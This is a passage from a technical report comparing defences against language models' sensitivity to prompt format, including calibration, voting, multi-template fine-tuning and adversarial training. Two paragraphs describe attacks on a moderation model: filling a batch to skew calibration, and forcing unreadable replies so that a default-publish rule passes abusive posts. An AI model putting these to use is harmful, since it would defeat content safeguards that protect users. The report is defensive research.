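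Batch Calibration is also poorly suited to defending against an attack, because all the prompts in each experimental batch shared one format. On a live service, an attacker chooses the layout of a single post, while other people's posts determine most of the average. If one post in a batch of 100 has a layout that shifts its number by 1.5, the average moves by only 0.015 and the correction misses almost all of the shift. Someone who can submit many posts could even exploit the method by filling the batch with obvious abuse. This would raise the average, and subtracting it could then push a borderline post below zero. Calibration is therefore suited to correcting a bias in the service's own template.

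Sensitivity-aware decoding, another method in the comparison, replaces 15% of the words or word fragments in a prompt with random ones, repeats this several times, and lowers the score of any answer whose probability varies a lot. It ranked worst of the five methods, at 4.3. Random words damage a prompt's content as well as its form, so they are a doubtful guide to the effects of punctuation.

### Combining several templates

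A template ensemble puts the same item into several templates and averages the probabilities, much as one can average over the orders of answer options. Seleznyov and colleagues used five templates. The spread fell on half of the models, but accuracy also fell. They inspected the individual templates and found that one bad template could lower the average.

Suppose an ensemble averages the probabilities from five templates on a two-option question. Four templates give the correct option a probability of 0.60 and the fifth gives it 0.05. The average is (4 × 0.60 + 0.05) / 5 = 0.49, so the ensemble returns the wrong option even though four of the five templates favour the right one. A majority vote would return the correct option.

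Voting also works without access to a model's probabilities. Seleznyov and colleagues tried it on ten of the tasks with two large models from early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3.

| Model | Method | Accuracy (%) | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One template | 56.3 | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | One template | 60.5 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | One template | 74.1 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Vote over five templates | 74.2 | 2.8 |
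| GPT-4.1 | One template | 62.4 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | Vote over five templates | 62.5 | 1.8 |

The large models were far steadier than the small ones, although their spread still reached 8 to 10 points on individual tasks. Voting reduced the spread in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and by at least 44% in nine of them. It did not lower accuracy, but it required five times as many calls and reduced the spread by less than two points on average.

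These figures probably understate what an attacker could do, since ten formats are a small sample. The prompts to the large models also included an instruction in capitals to output only the answer, which may have prevented some failures. Sadrieh points out that run-time remedies help only while the operator keeps using them, and this applies to voting.

### Fine-tuning on varied layouts

Training had little effect on the spread in this comparison, though it should be able to make a lasting change. Seleznyov and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds a small set of new weights to a model and trains only those. They trained each model on up to 1,000 items per task, none of them from the test, with copies of the items in several formats. The spread fell on one model, rose on another and did not change significantly on the other six. A version with a consistency loss, which penalises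 the model for answering differently in different formats, had a higher spread and lower accuracy on every model.

Accuracy rose because the models had practised on the same tasks. When the training data was instead about 50,000 short-answer items from a general instruction dataset, accuracy fell below that of the models without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models' results hardly changed on new combinations of familiar separators, capitals and spacing, but this is weak evidence on whether robustness carries over, since the training had produced almost no robustness.

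Su and colleagues also got a disappointing result from training with random separators. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on a general instruction dataset twice, once with the usual line break in the chat template (the fixed text around each message) and once with a random separator in its place. The spread in MMLU scores was 1.2 points after ordinary training and 2.2 points after training with random separators. They attribute this to the training data, which contained no prompts with solved examples, so the model was never trained on the situation in which separators matter.

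However, Llama-3.2-3B's scores varied by only about one point after ordinary fine-tuning, which is too little to show whether random separators help. The study gives no scores for the model before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether ordinary training removed the sensitivity or the model had little to begin with.

### Training on several forms of the same question

Better results come from an experiment that varied much more than punctuation. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote multiple-choice questions in three other forms. The ferry question would look like this:

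| Form | Question about a ferry that leaves at 9:40 and takes 35 minutes | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | When does it arrive? A: 9:40, B: 10:15, C: 10:35, D: 11:00 | B |
| True or false | It arrives at 10:35. Is this correct? | False |
| Fill in the blank | It arrives at ____. | 10:15 |
| Open | When does it arrive? | 10:15 |

These forms test the same fact but set slightly different tasks. A model can reject 10:35 without working out the right time, and it has a 50% chance of guessing "true" or "false" correctly. A difference in score between the forms is therefore only partly due to format, whereas a difference between two separators would be entirely due to format.

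Four language models screened 80,694 questions from six English and Chinese benchmarks and kept those that made sense without their options and had a single answer that a program could grade. The same models then wrote and reviewed three versions of each question in every form, which left 11,842 questions and 142,104 versions. Human annotators checked a sample and judged that 92% of the rewrites preserved the intended answer, so some apparent inconsistency comes from faulty rewrites.

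Liu and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to update all the weights of GLM4-9B, an open model, in one pass through the data. Full training used all four forms of all 9,476 training questions. FormatMix, which needed fewer training examples, used all four forms for only 30% of the questions and multiple choice for the rest. The researchers chose that 30% either at random or by picking the questions on which the model's accuracy before fine-tuning varied most between forms. A control group had as many training examples as FormatMix, all multiple-choice.

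A model counted as solving a question in a given form if it answered at least two of the three versions correctly. The table shows the results on 2,366 new questions, in per cent.

| Training | Solved in at least one form | Solved in all four forms | Multiple choice | True or false | Fill in the blank | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 12.1 | 47.7 | 62.6 | 24.8 | 26.6 |
| All four forms | 92.2 | 19.6 | 52.7 | 77.5 | 32.5 | 34.2 |
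| FormatMix, random 30% | 90.4 | 17.0 | 51.6 | 73.9 | 28.0 | 30.7 |
| FormatMix, most variable 30% | 90.2 | 17.8 | 51.1 | 73.9 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| Multiple choice only | 81.6 | 12.1 | 53.2 | 63.5 | 22.6 | 26.6 |

Extra training on multiple-choice questions improved multiple-choice results but barely changed consistency, so the other gains must have come from the variety of forms. Expanding 30% of the questions produced up to three-quarters of the improvement in the all-four figure with less than half of the training examples. With Llama-3.1-8B, full training doubled the all-four figure from 6.7% to 13.4%, but choosing the most variable questions was not clearly better than choosing at random.

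Liu and colleagues measure robustness by dividing the share of questions a model solves in all four forms by the share it solves in at least one. For GLM4-9B, this ratio rose from 15.8% to 21.3%. The difference between the two shares, which is the share of questions solved in some forms but not others, is less encouraging because it also rose, from 64.6% before training to 72.6% after full training. The model became able to solve many more questions in at least one form, but it still could not solve most of these in every form.

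An attacker who could choose the form of each question would therefore have more questions on which that choice matters, but the lowest score the attacker could force would rise from 12.1% to 19.6%. The larger GLM4-32B scored 26.0% on this measure before any extra training and 31.1% after full training.

No experiment trained the model on three of the four forms and tested it on the fourth, so it is unknown whether the training transfers to an unfamiliar form. Such an experiment would settle the question and could use the existing data. The multiple-choice control suggests that training on one form alone does not carry over to the others. On BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of difficult reasoning tasks, the questions were new but the forms were familiar, and the gains were small. Full training raised accuracy from 23.4% to 24.6% on open questions, from 54.3% to 55.2% on multiple choice, and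 by 0.1 points on true-or-false questions.

### Wrong answers and unreadable ones

Many prompts also specify a format for the answer, often so that another program can read it, and this adds another way to fail. Suppose a program asks the multiple-choice ferry question, where B is correct, and requires a reply in JSON, a standard data format, with the answer in a single labelled field.

| Reply | Can the program read it? | Is the answer right? |
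|---|---|---|
| {"answer": "B"} | Yes | Yes |
| {"answer": "C"} | Yes | No |
| {"answer": "B"} inside a Markdown code block | No | Yes |
| "The ferry arrives at 10:35." | No | No |

Unreadable replies score no points, even when they contain the right answer. Suppose a plain template gets 78 of 100 questions right, with every reply readable. With the JSON template, 40 replies are readable and 30 of those are right, so the spread between the two scores is 48 points. But if 45 of the 60 unreadable replies contain the right answer, the model answered 75 questions correctly with the JSON template. Unreadable replies then account for 45 points of the spread, and worse answers for the other 3.

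Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured how often this happens with four models, seven question-answering tasks and five templates. The templates asked for a plain answer, JSON, labelled fields, labelled fields between start and end markers, or some reasoning followed by an answer. Each model answered 200 questions per task with each template, five times over, for a total of 140,000 replies. The index is the spread in accuracy, and a companion index is the spread in the share of readable replies.

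| Model | Spread in accuracy (points) | Spread in readable replies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

The most extreme case was Microsoft's Phi-4 with the JSON template. It began 85.3% of its replies with the marks that open a code block, although the prompt forbade Markdown. Only 2.8% of its replies were readable and 0.7% were correct. Mehta padded the prompts with spaces to make their lengths similar. The results were almost the same for the prompts whose lengths matched most closely, so length does not explain the differences.

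After allowing for differences between models, tasks and templates, Mehta found that each extra point of readable replies went with 0.82 points of extra accuracy. Some link was inevitable, because the scoring counted every unreadable reply as wrong:

accuracy = share of readable replies × accuracy among readable replies

This equation does not give the score that the unreadable replies would have received. Only a quarter of Phi-4's few readable JSON replies were right (0.7 / 2.8), whereas its best templates averaged at least 76%, so the readable replies were clearly not typical. The study also cut off every reply at 24 tokens. A model that gave its reasoning as requested could easily run out of room before answering, which would make the template look worse than it is.

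The obvious fix is a program that accepts more kinds of reply, for instance by removing code-block markers before reading the contents. Hua and colleagues found that carefully designed extraction rules gave scores about as stable as those from a language-model judge. Constrained decoding restricts the model at each step to tokens that keep the reply valid, which would prevent Phi-4 from opening a code block. Mehta recommends this but did not test it.

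Seleznyov and colleagues provide indirect evidence that it would help. They scored each model once on the text it wrote and once by picking the most probable of the valid answers, which guarantees a valid reply. The second method raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy from 55% to 66% and cut its standard deviation across formats from 16 points to 1.5. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy stayed at 63%, and its standard deviation fell from about 5.5 points to 3. Gemma's sensitivity to format seems to have come mostly from the form of its replies, while much of Llama's remained when every reply was valid. A poster by Seleznyov and colleagues reports that on long mathematical answers, which can't be picked from a list, the steadier way of generating text differed from model to model.

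Su and colleagues scored their open models by comparing the probabilities of the valid options, so the separator's large effect on those models' MMLU scores could not have come from unreadable replies. They had to score GPT-4o on its written replies, and they wrote their own search pattern because the standard one failed to extract the answers correctly. Some of the variation in GPT-4o's scores may therefore come from replies that the new pattern also missed, which the study does not separate from wrong answers.

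Unreadable replies and wrong answers call for different defences. A program can detect an unreadable reply immediately, so it can ask again or apply constrained decoding, without retraining the model or comparing templates. Filtering incoming prompts does not help, because the fault is in the output. A wrong answer in valid JSON can be read normally, so the operator has to compare answers across several templates to catch it, and the developer has to train a model that depends less on layout to prevent it. If the program takes a vote among the answers, it should leave out unreadable replies instead of counting them as votes for a default answer.

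Default answers can also turn an unreadable reply into a security problem. If a moderation system publishes every post for which it receives no clear verdict, an attacker can get an abusive post published by using a layout that makes the model reply in the wrong form. Holding posts without a clear verdict for review prevents this, but it lets an attacker fill the review queue.

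## Fine-tuning on many phrasings of the same task

When Seleznyov and colleagues fine-tuned models on varied separators and capitalisation, the spread hardly changed. Templates written by different people vary much more, because they also differ in wording, the order of their parts and how they ask the question. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained four models on such templates and tested them on new tasks with new templates.

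The experiments used four base models, which have had no instruction tuning: Llama3.2-1B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B. The last number in each name is the size in billions of parameters. The 48 training datasets covered tasks such as answering questions, summarising and sorting texts by topic. The 11 test datasets covered other tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each test dataset had 5 to 15 human-written templates from PromptSource, a public collection.

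Here is an invented question in two templates modelled on those of one test dataset:

```
The ferry left late. What's the best option?
- The engine would not start
- The sea was very calm
We are looking for a cause
```

```
Pick the more likely continuation to the following sentence: The ferry left late as a result of:
- The engine would not start
- The sea was very calm
```

The wording changes along with the layout, so these experiments do not isolate the effect of prompt structure.

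The main score is Rouge-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures the longest sequence of words that the reply and the correct answer share in the same order. A wrong answer can earn partial credit. "The sea was very calm" scores 0.2 here because it shares the word "The" with the correct answer. The worst-template score is the lowest score of any template on each dataset, averaged over the 11 datasets.

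### Four ways to fill a batch

Training processes the prompts in small groups called batches and adjusts the model's weights after each batch. Sadrieh and Štefánik compared four ways of choosing which prompts go in the same batch. The table shows how each would fill batches of four prompts, using questions 1 to 4 and templates A and B.

| Strategy | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Single template | 1A, 2A, 3A, 4A | None, as template B is never used |
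| All shuffled | 3B, 1A, 4B, 2B | 2A, 4A, 1B, 3A |
| One at a time | 1A, 2A, 3A, 4A | 1B, 2B, 3B, 4B |
| All in one batch | 1A, 1B, 2A, 2B | 3A, 3B, 4A, 4B |

The baseline was ordinary fine-tuning on a single template. The other three strategies are forms of multi-template fine-tuning. They use the same prompts and differ only in which prompts contribute to the same weight update.

### Two added losses

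The study also tested two kinds of consistency training, PPCL and CoIN. Each adds a term to the usual cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

PPCL (prompt perturbation consistency learning) penalises the model for giving different probabilities in different templates. For one question in two templates, the loss is

L = λ₁ · CE₁ + λ₂ · CE₂ + λ₃ · JS(p, q)

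where CE₁ and CE₂ are the two cross-entropies, p and q are the model's output probabilities in the two templates, and the λs are weights. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far p and q are from their average m:

JS(p, q) = ½ · Σ p(y) log(p(y) / m(y)) + ½ · Σ q(y) log(q(y) / m(y))

Suppose a model must choose between 10:15 (correct) and 10:35, and gives 10:15 a probability of 0.9 in one template and 0.5 in the other. The cross-entropies are 0.11 and 0.69 and the divergence is 0.10, so with all weights set to 1 the loss is 0.90. If the model gave 10:15 a probability of only 0.1 in both templates, the divergence would be zero because the predictions would be identical. Only the cross-entropies, at 2.30 each, would then push the model towards the right answer.

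CoIN (contrastive instruction tuning) works on the model's hidden states instead of its output. It pulls together the states for the same question in different templates and pushes apart the states for different questions:

L = CE + λ · L_con

L_con = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the states for the same question in two templates. Each s⁻ is the similarity between the states for that question and for a different one. The constant τ, set to 0.05, magnifies small differences.

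For example, a ferry question in template A might have a similarity of 0.80 to the same question in template B, 0.85 to a train question in template A, and 0.60 to the same train question in template C. L_con is then 1.32, which is high because the shared template makes two different questions look more alike than two versions of the same one. If training changes the first two similarities to 0.90 and 0.80, L_con falls to 0.13.

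### Effect on the worst template

The table gives the worst-template scores. The last column is the spread divided by the average score, calculated from the published scores after averaging them over the four models.

| Training | Llama3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Gap as share of average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single template | 0.210 | 0.519 | 0.308 | 0.416 | 56 |
| All shuffled | 0.310 | 0.458 | 0.406 | 0.485 | 45 |
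| One at a time | 0.363 | 0.493 | 0.449 | 0.462 | 42 |
| All in one batch | 0.379 | 0.464 | 0.452 | 0.467 | 40 |
| PPCL | 0.316 | 0.470 | 0.368 | 0.480 | 47 |
| CoIN | 0.302 | 0.530 | 0.392 | 0.480 | 43 |

On the two small models, every method that used several templates raised the worst-template score. Using one template per batch raised it from 0.210 to 0.363 on Llama3.2-1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 on Qwen3-0.6B. Part of this gain came from longer training, because more templates mean more prompts and so more weight updates. Training on a single template for about as many updates gave scores of 0.242 and 0.354, which accounts for about a fifth of the gain on Llama3.2-1B and a third on Qwen3-0.6B.

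Even so, a large gap remained with every method. Sadrieh and Štefánik put it at 57% of the average score for the single-template baseline and 40% to 47% after training on several templates.

They recommend one template per batch because they think putting all of a question's templates in one batch narrows the gap mainly by lowering the best scores. The single-batch approach did lower the best scores, but on the two small models its worst-template scores were slightly higher than with one template per batch. An operator mainly worried about attacks therefore has no clear reason to prefer either method.

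PPCL and CoIN rarely justified their extra complexity. On the small models, both had lower worst-template scores than training with one template per batch. CoIN had the highest average score on Qwen3-8B, but simply shuffling all the templates gave a slightly higher worst-template score.

Llama3.1-8B is the exception to the general improvement. Its worst-template score was already 0.519 after training on a single template, and every multi-template method except CoIN lowered it. Sadrieh and Štefánik suggest that the model had less room to improve and note that it did most of its learning in the first 1,000 adjustments.

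Sadrieh's master's thesis, which used nearly the same set-up, does not show this exception. The worst-template score on Llama3.1-8B was 0.495 after training on each dataset's first template, and every multi-template method scored at least slightly higher. PPCL scored 0.563 in the thesis, compared with 0.470 in the later paper. The test templates differed slightly, but PPCL trained on the same kind of templates in both. Neither work reports repeated training runs, so differences of a few hundredths between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

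Operators who cannot fine-tune a model can put solved examples in the prompt. With four examples, Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning had a worst-template score of 0.469, higher than after single-template training and close to the best score in its column. However, the examples came from the test datasets, and the method did much worse on both Llama models. It also makes every prompt longer.

### Right answers and expected replies

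Sadrieh and Štefánik also checked whether the models assigned the highest probability to the correct answer in a fixed list. Most of the improvement disappeared on this measure. Using one template per batch raised Llama3.2-1B's worst-template accuracy only from 40.3% to 41.8%, and Qwen3-0.6B's stayed at about 43%. Putting all templates in one batch lowered Llama3.2-1B's worst-template accuracy to 35.0%.

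Much of the gain in written replies may therefore come from models learning to reply in the expected form to unfamiliar templates, rather than from choosing the right answer more often. Sadrieh and Štefánik prefer to score written replies because deployed models write their answers. That is a good reason, but an operator whose task has a fixed list of answers might get much of the same benefit from constrained decoding, without training.

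The two small models also scored only slightly better than guessing. They averaged 47% to 50%, while guessing would score roughly 42% on average because the test questions have two, three or four possible answers. The models had little ability on these tasks for a bad template to disrupt, so they are a poor guide to how training would affect a model that usually gets the answer right.

### Familiar and unfamiliar templates

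A model trained on several templates should at least be robust to those templates. Sadrieh tested this with new examples from the training datasets. The table compares the spread on these familiar tasks and templates with the spread on the 11 new tasks. Rouge-L scores are multiplied by 100 to give points.

| Model | Familiar: single template | Familiar: all shuffled | New: single template | New: all shuffled |
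|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 18.1 | 6.2 | 36.2 | 31.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 21.9 | 6.2 | 23.6 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20.2 | 7.0 | 25.5 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.4 | 18.3 | 27.7 | 28.3 |

In three of the four models, multi-template fine-tuning removed about two-thirds of the spread on familiar templates. On new tasks with new templates, it removed less than a quarter in every model. Qwen3-8B improved little in either case, and Sadrieh suspects this is because he did not train its output layer.

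The comparison changes the tasks and the templates together, so it cannot show which of them causes the difference. Either way, an operator who trains a model on ten known templates and tests it on the same ten will greatly overestimate the protection, because an attacker can use another template.

Training on more templates helps. On new tasks, Qwen3-0.6B's worst-template score rose from 0.379 with one template per dataset to 0.392 with three and 0.452 with all of them (6.3 on average). Llama3.2-1B improved less steadily, scoring 0.274 with one template, 0.326 with two, 0.269 with three and 0.375 with all of them.

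Choosing a good template did not make up for training on only one. Sadrieh used earlier results to pick the best and the worst template for each dataset, then trained the two small models on each choice. Qwen3-0.6B had a higher worst-template score after training on the supposedly worst templates (0.414) than on the supposedly best (0.352). The two models agreed on the best template for only about 30% of the datasets.

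### Why the added losses did not carry over

To find out why CoIN helped so little, Sadrieh and Štefánik measured how much more similar a model's states were for the same question in different templates than for different questions. At the last token of the correct answer, where CoIN applies its loss, the difference was 0.74 to 0.79 with CoIN and at most 0.063 with any other method, so the training did achieve its objective.

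When a model in use starts answering, it has only the prompt to work from. At the last token of the prompt, CoIN's advantage shrank to 0.03 or less on the Qwen models, and on the Llama models it did worse than the best of the simpler strategies. CoIN had mostly taught the models to separate questions when the answer was already present.

To correct this, Sadrieh applied the loss at the end of the prompt in the two small models. The difference there rose from 0.21 to 0.61 on Llama3.2-1B and from 0.08 to 0.61 on Qwen3-0.6B. But the average score fell by 0.4 points on Llama and 4.4 on Qwen, and the answers became no more consistent. Across the other methods, models with a larger difference at the end of the prompt tended to score higher, but increasing the difference directly did not improve the two small models.

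On familiar tasks, PPCL reduced the divergence between Llama3.2-1B's outputs in different templates to 0.024, compared with 0.109 after single-template training. But ordinary training with all templates in one batch reached 0.026 without PPCL's added loss. On new tasks, the divergence with PPCL was 0.088, higher than the 0.070 after single-template training. Compared with the same baseline, PPCL also reduced Qwen3-0.6B's divergence on familiar tasks but increased it on new ones. On the two larger models, PPCL reduced divergence on new tasks, but by about as much as ordinary multi-template fine-tuning.

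Better settings might improve both methods, since the researchers tuned PPCL's weight λ₃ only on the small models and took CoIN's settings from its original paper. They argue that poor tuning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because both losses changed the quantities they were meant to change.

### Conflicting gradients

Each prompt in a batch produces a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change to each weight would affect the error. The program averages these lists before adjusting the weights. If one template's gradient for a weight is +4 and another's is −3, the two nearly cancel out, leaving an average of +0.5.

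Sadrieh and Štefánik calculated a separate gradient for each template while training the Llama models with all templates in one batch. The gradients from at least two templates had opposite signs on 57% of the weights in Llama3.2-1B and 64% of the trained weights in Llama3.1-8B. Averaging shrank the gradients by 18% to 20%. The gradients still pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.54 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones).

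The conflict was greatest in the early layers. In Llama3.1-8B, the share of weights with conflicting signs fell by about 23 percentage points between the first and last layers. This fits the idea that the conflict comes from the prompt's surface form, which should matter less once the model has extracted the prompt's meaning.

Sadrieh and Štefánik conclude that mixing templates in a batch forces the model into a compromise, and that using one template per batch avoids this. The measurements only partly support that conclusion:

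- A weight counts as conflicted if any two templates disagree about it, which makes high figures likely. With five templates and completely random signs, 94% of the weights would be in conflict.
- The study does not measure how often different questions in the same template disagree. Every batch contains that kind of conflict too, and models learn despite it.
- Using one template per batch spreads the conflict over time instead of removing it, since each batch can partly undo the previous one.
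- The strategy with the most conflict in each batch had the highest worst-template scores on both small models.

### Variation on a single question

Sadrieh's thesis proposes two ways to resolve the conflict while keeping all templates in one batch. He judges them mainly by how much the score on a single question varies between templates. For a question with scores s₁ … s_k in k templates and an average score s̄, the variance is

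v = (1/k) · Σ (s_l − s̄)²

A question that a model gets right in two of four templates has a variance of 0.25, and one that it gets right in all four has a variance of zero. A question that it always gets wrong also has a variance of zero, so Sadrieh averages the variance only over questions on which at least one template scores 0.375 or more.

This measure detects changes that the spread misses, as in the four-question example at the start of this report, where the spread was zero although every answer changed. To measure how much the spread leaves out, Sadrieh calculates

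interaction = 1 − (spread between the templates' average scores) / (average spread on a single question)

The result is 1 in the four-question example and 0 when one template is best on every question and another is always worst. The 54% mentioned earlier is the average of this measure. The measure was above 70% on a test of word meanings but only 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates did badly on nearly every question. Replacing the bad templates would therefore help on HellaSwag, but much less on the word-meaning test.

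### Merging the gradients

Sadrieh's methods, Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE, adapt techniques that other researchers developed for combining several fine-tuned models into one. Suppose three templates give gradients of +4, +2 and −3 for a weight, which average +1. Prompt-TIES combines them in three steps:

1. Set the smallest 20% of the values in each template's gradient to zero. Assume that all three values here are large enough to survive.
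2. Add up the values for each weight and keep the sign of the total. Here the total is +3, so the sign is positive.
3. Average only the values with that sign. Here the result is (4 + 2) / 2 = +3.

The weight moves three times as far as it would with an ordinary average, and the third template has no influence on the distance. Prompt-DARE changes only the first step of the method. It drops a random 20% of the values and divides the rest by 0.8 to keep their average size the same. If it drops the +2, the other two become +5 and −3.75, and the result is +5. Both methods must store a separate gradient for every template, so a dataset with ten templates needs ten times the memory for gradients.

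The table shows the results on new tasks for the two small models, whose weights Sadrieh trained in full.

| Model | Training | Average score | Worst-template score | Variance per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | All shuffled | 0.522 | 0.309 | 0.114 |
| Llama3.2-1B | All in one batch | 0.504 | 0.289 | 0.119 |
| Llama3.2-1B | Prompt-TIES | 0.500 | 0.304 | 0.067 |
| Llama3.2-1B | Prompt-DARE | 0.481 | 0.331 | 0.063 |
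| Qwen3-0.6B | All shuffled | 0.548 | 0.441 | 0.124 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | All in one batch | 0.547 | 0.434 | 0.111 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Prompt-TIES | 0.541 | 0.440 | 0.056 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Prompt-DARE | 0.540 | 0.441 | 0.056 |

Merging the gradients reduced the variance per question by 44% to 50% compared with ordinary averaging. The worst-template score rose only a little, so an attacker who uses one template for every question could do almost as much damage as before. An attacker who chooses a template for each question might do less damage than before, but confirming this would require knowing how many questions the models got right in every template, which the thesis does not report.

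The reduction also depends on how it is measured. If the average includes only questions that a model answers exactly with at least one template, the variance falls by 25% to 35% instead of by nearly half. When the models choose from a fixed list of answers, it falls by at most 11%.

Sadrieh also examined six cause-and-effect questions, each with seven templates, on which Llama3.2-1B's answers had varied most after training with shuffled templates. On four of the questions, the model trained with Prompt-TIES gave the same answer for all seven templates, and three of those answers were right. On the fourth, it wrongly answered every time that a couple who got engaged then "took some time apart". Correct answers rose from 20 to 29 out of 42. But the questions were chosen because the comparison model was least consistent on them, so almost any other model would probably have looked more consistent.

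Merging had no clear advantage on the two 8-billion-parameter models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA. PPCL had the lowest variance on Llama3.1-8B (0.022, compared with 0.026 for Prompt-TIES), and on Qwen3-8B merging made almost no difference. Sadrieh blames LoRA, because the small matrices it adds may not line up between templates as weight-by-weight merging requires. Model size could be the reason instead, because the larger models varied much less to begin with and he did not train any model both with and without LoRA.

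### Training for one narrow task

Many operators need a model for only one task, and multi-template fine-tuning looks more effective in that case. In *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning*, Meng, Cao and Pottinger (2025) trained models to label table columns. For example, given "Nairobi, Lagos, Accra" and a list of possible labels, the model should answer "Location".

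Their prompts had an instruction, the column's values and the list of labels. One set of models trained on a single template (instruction, labels, values). Another set trained on that template and two others with the parts in different orders (values, instruction, labels) and (instruction, values, labels). The researchers then tested all the models on the shared template and on two new wordings, one plain and one full of chatty filler.

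The table gives F1 scores in per cent on one of their two datasets, after training on 0.5% of the available columns.

| Model | Training templates | Shared template | Chatty wording | Plain new wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 Base | 1 | 47.0 | 20.0 | 41.0 |
| FLAN-T5 Base | 3 | 51.9 | 51.2 | 51.7 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 1 | 59.5 | 52.2 | 55.3 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 3 | 63.0 | 62.9 | 62.4 |
| FLAN-UL2 | 1 | 61.5 | 53.3 | 57.7 |
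| FLAN-UL2 | 3 | 66.4 | 65.4 | 66.1 |

With three training templates, no model's score varied by more than 3.3 points between the test wordings, on either dataset and with up to 2% of the columns. Training on three templates also meant three times as many prompts as training on one, which could explain some of the gain. Meng and colleagues therefore also kept the number of prompts equal by comparing one template on all the columns with three templates on a third of them. FLAN-UL2's variation still fell, from nearly 4 points with one template to 2.3 with three.

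Of the new wordings, the chatty one puts the instruction first, then the values, then the labels, and the plain one starts with the values. The models trained on three templates had seen both orders in training, while the models trained on one had never seen the values come before the labels. The study therefore shows that robustness can extend to new wording in a familiar order, but it does not test whether it extends to an unfamiliar order. The three templates also used different samples of each column's values, so some of the benefit may come from more varied content.

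The results were less reassuring for Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers trained in full. After the model was trained on one template, its score fell by an average of 58 points on the new wordings. Training on three templates restored its score on the plain wording and added 33 points on the chatty one, though a large gap probably remained.

A model trained on a single template can still cope with rephrased prompts. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) describes 12 models trained with one template to draw random numbers from a specified distribution. The researchers then rephrased the request as a question, put its parameters in JSON or added an irrelevant sentence. The trained models varied less between these versions of the prompt than the untrained ones did, and they were more accurate on their worst version than the untrained models were on their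 best.

### What an attacker could still find

No one in these experiments searched for a template that would break the trained model. Sadrieh and Štefánik's worst-template score is the lowest among 5 to 15 templates per dataset, all written by people who wanted the model to understand the task. A search like that of Sclar and colleagues could find worse templates, so Llama3.2-1B's score of 0.363 is an upper limit on its worst-case score.

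The results also come from models of at most 8 billion parameters and mostly from tasks with short answers. Larger models might learn more from varied templates, and long answers could vary in ways these scores do not capture. Larger-scale tests would need even more computing than the paper's experiments, which took about 2,800 hours on high-end graphics processors.

All the templates in these studies were also fixed before training began, so training never adapted to the model's remaining weaknesses. It would have done so if the developer had kept searching for prompts that still made the model fail and trained on those.

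## Training against worst-case prompts

Adversarial training alternates between searching for versions of each prompt on which the model does badly and adjusting the weights so that it does better on them. Each adjustment can create new weak points, so the search has to continue throughout training. The aim is

min_θ E [ max_{x′ ∈ S(x)} L(θ; x′, y) ]

where θ is the model's weights, x is a prompt, y is the correct answer and L is the loss. S(x) is the set of prompts that pose the same task as x, and E is the average over the training items. The inner "max" picks the version of each prompt with the highest loss, as an attacker would. The outer "min" chooses the weights that make this highest loss as low as possible.

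Multi-template fine-tuning minimises the average loss across layouts, whereas adversarial training minimises the worst loss, so the two can favour different models. Suppose one model gives the correct answer to a two-option question a probability of 0.90 in two layouts and 0.27 in a third. Its losses are 0.1, 0.1 and 1.3, which average 0.5. Another model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.55 in all three layouts, so its loss is always 0.6. Multi-template fine-tuning favours the first model, which an attacker can defeat with the third layout. Adversarial training favours the second, which is less confident in the first two layouts but correct in all three.

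### Why text makes the search hard

Researchers first used adversarial training widely on image classifiers, where searching for worst-case inputs is fairly easy. A program can change every pixel by a tiny amount in the direction that raises the loss, and the picture will almost certainly still show the same thing. Words and punctuation marks don't allow tiny changes. A gradient may indicate that the numbers representing a comma should move slightly in some direction, but there may be no other character at the new position.

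The program could instead try many real layouts, but this takes a lot of compute. Testing 320 of them, as Sclar and colleagues did for GPT-3.5, on each of 2,000 training prompts would take 640,000 runs of the model, and the results would become outdated as training changed the weights.

The program also needs a way to determine which prompts belong in S(x), because training on a prompt with a different correct answer from x would teach the model to give wrong answers.

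### Searching over the order of solved examples

Reordering the solved examples in a prompt avoids the second difficulty, because it normally leaves the task the same. In *PEARL*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) used this to build an attack and a defence. They gave Llama-3-8B prompts with two to six examples and tried every order. The attack succeeded on an item if the score under the worst order was at most half the average over all orders. It succeeded on more than half of the items in one task and more than 80% in the other.

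Trying every order during training would be too slow, so they trained a second, smaller network to propose harmful ones. This network reads the examples, the new question and its correct answer, and produces a table of scores for putting each example in each place. A procedure called the Sinkhorn algorithm then repeatedly rescales the rows and columns until each adds up to 1. With two examples, it might work like this:

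| | Score, place 1 | Score, place 2 | Rescaled, place 1 | Rescaled, place 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Example 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.26 |

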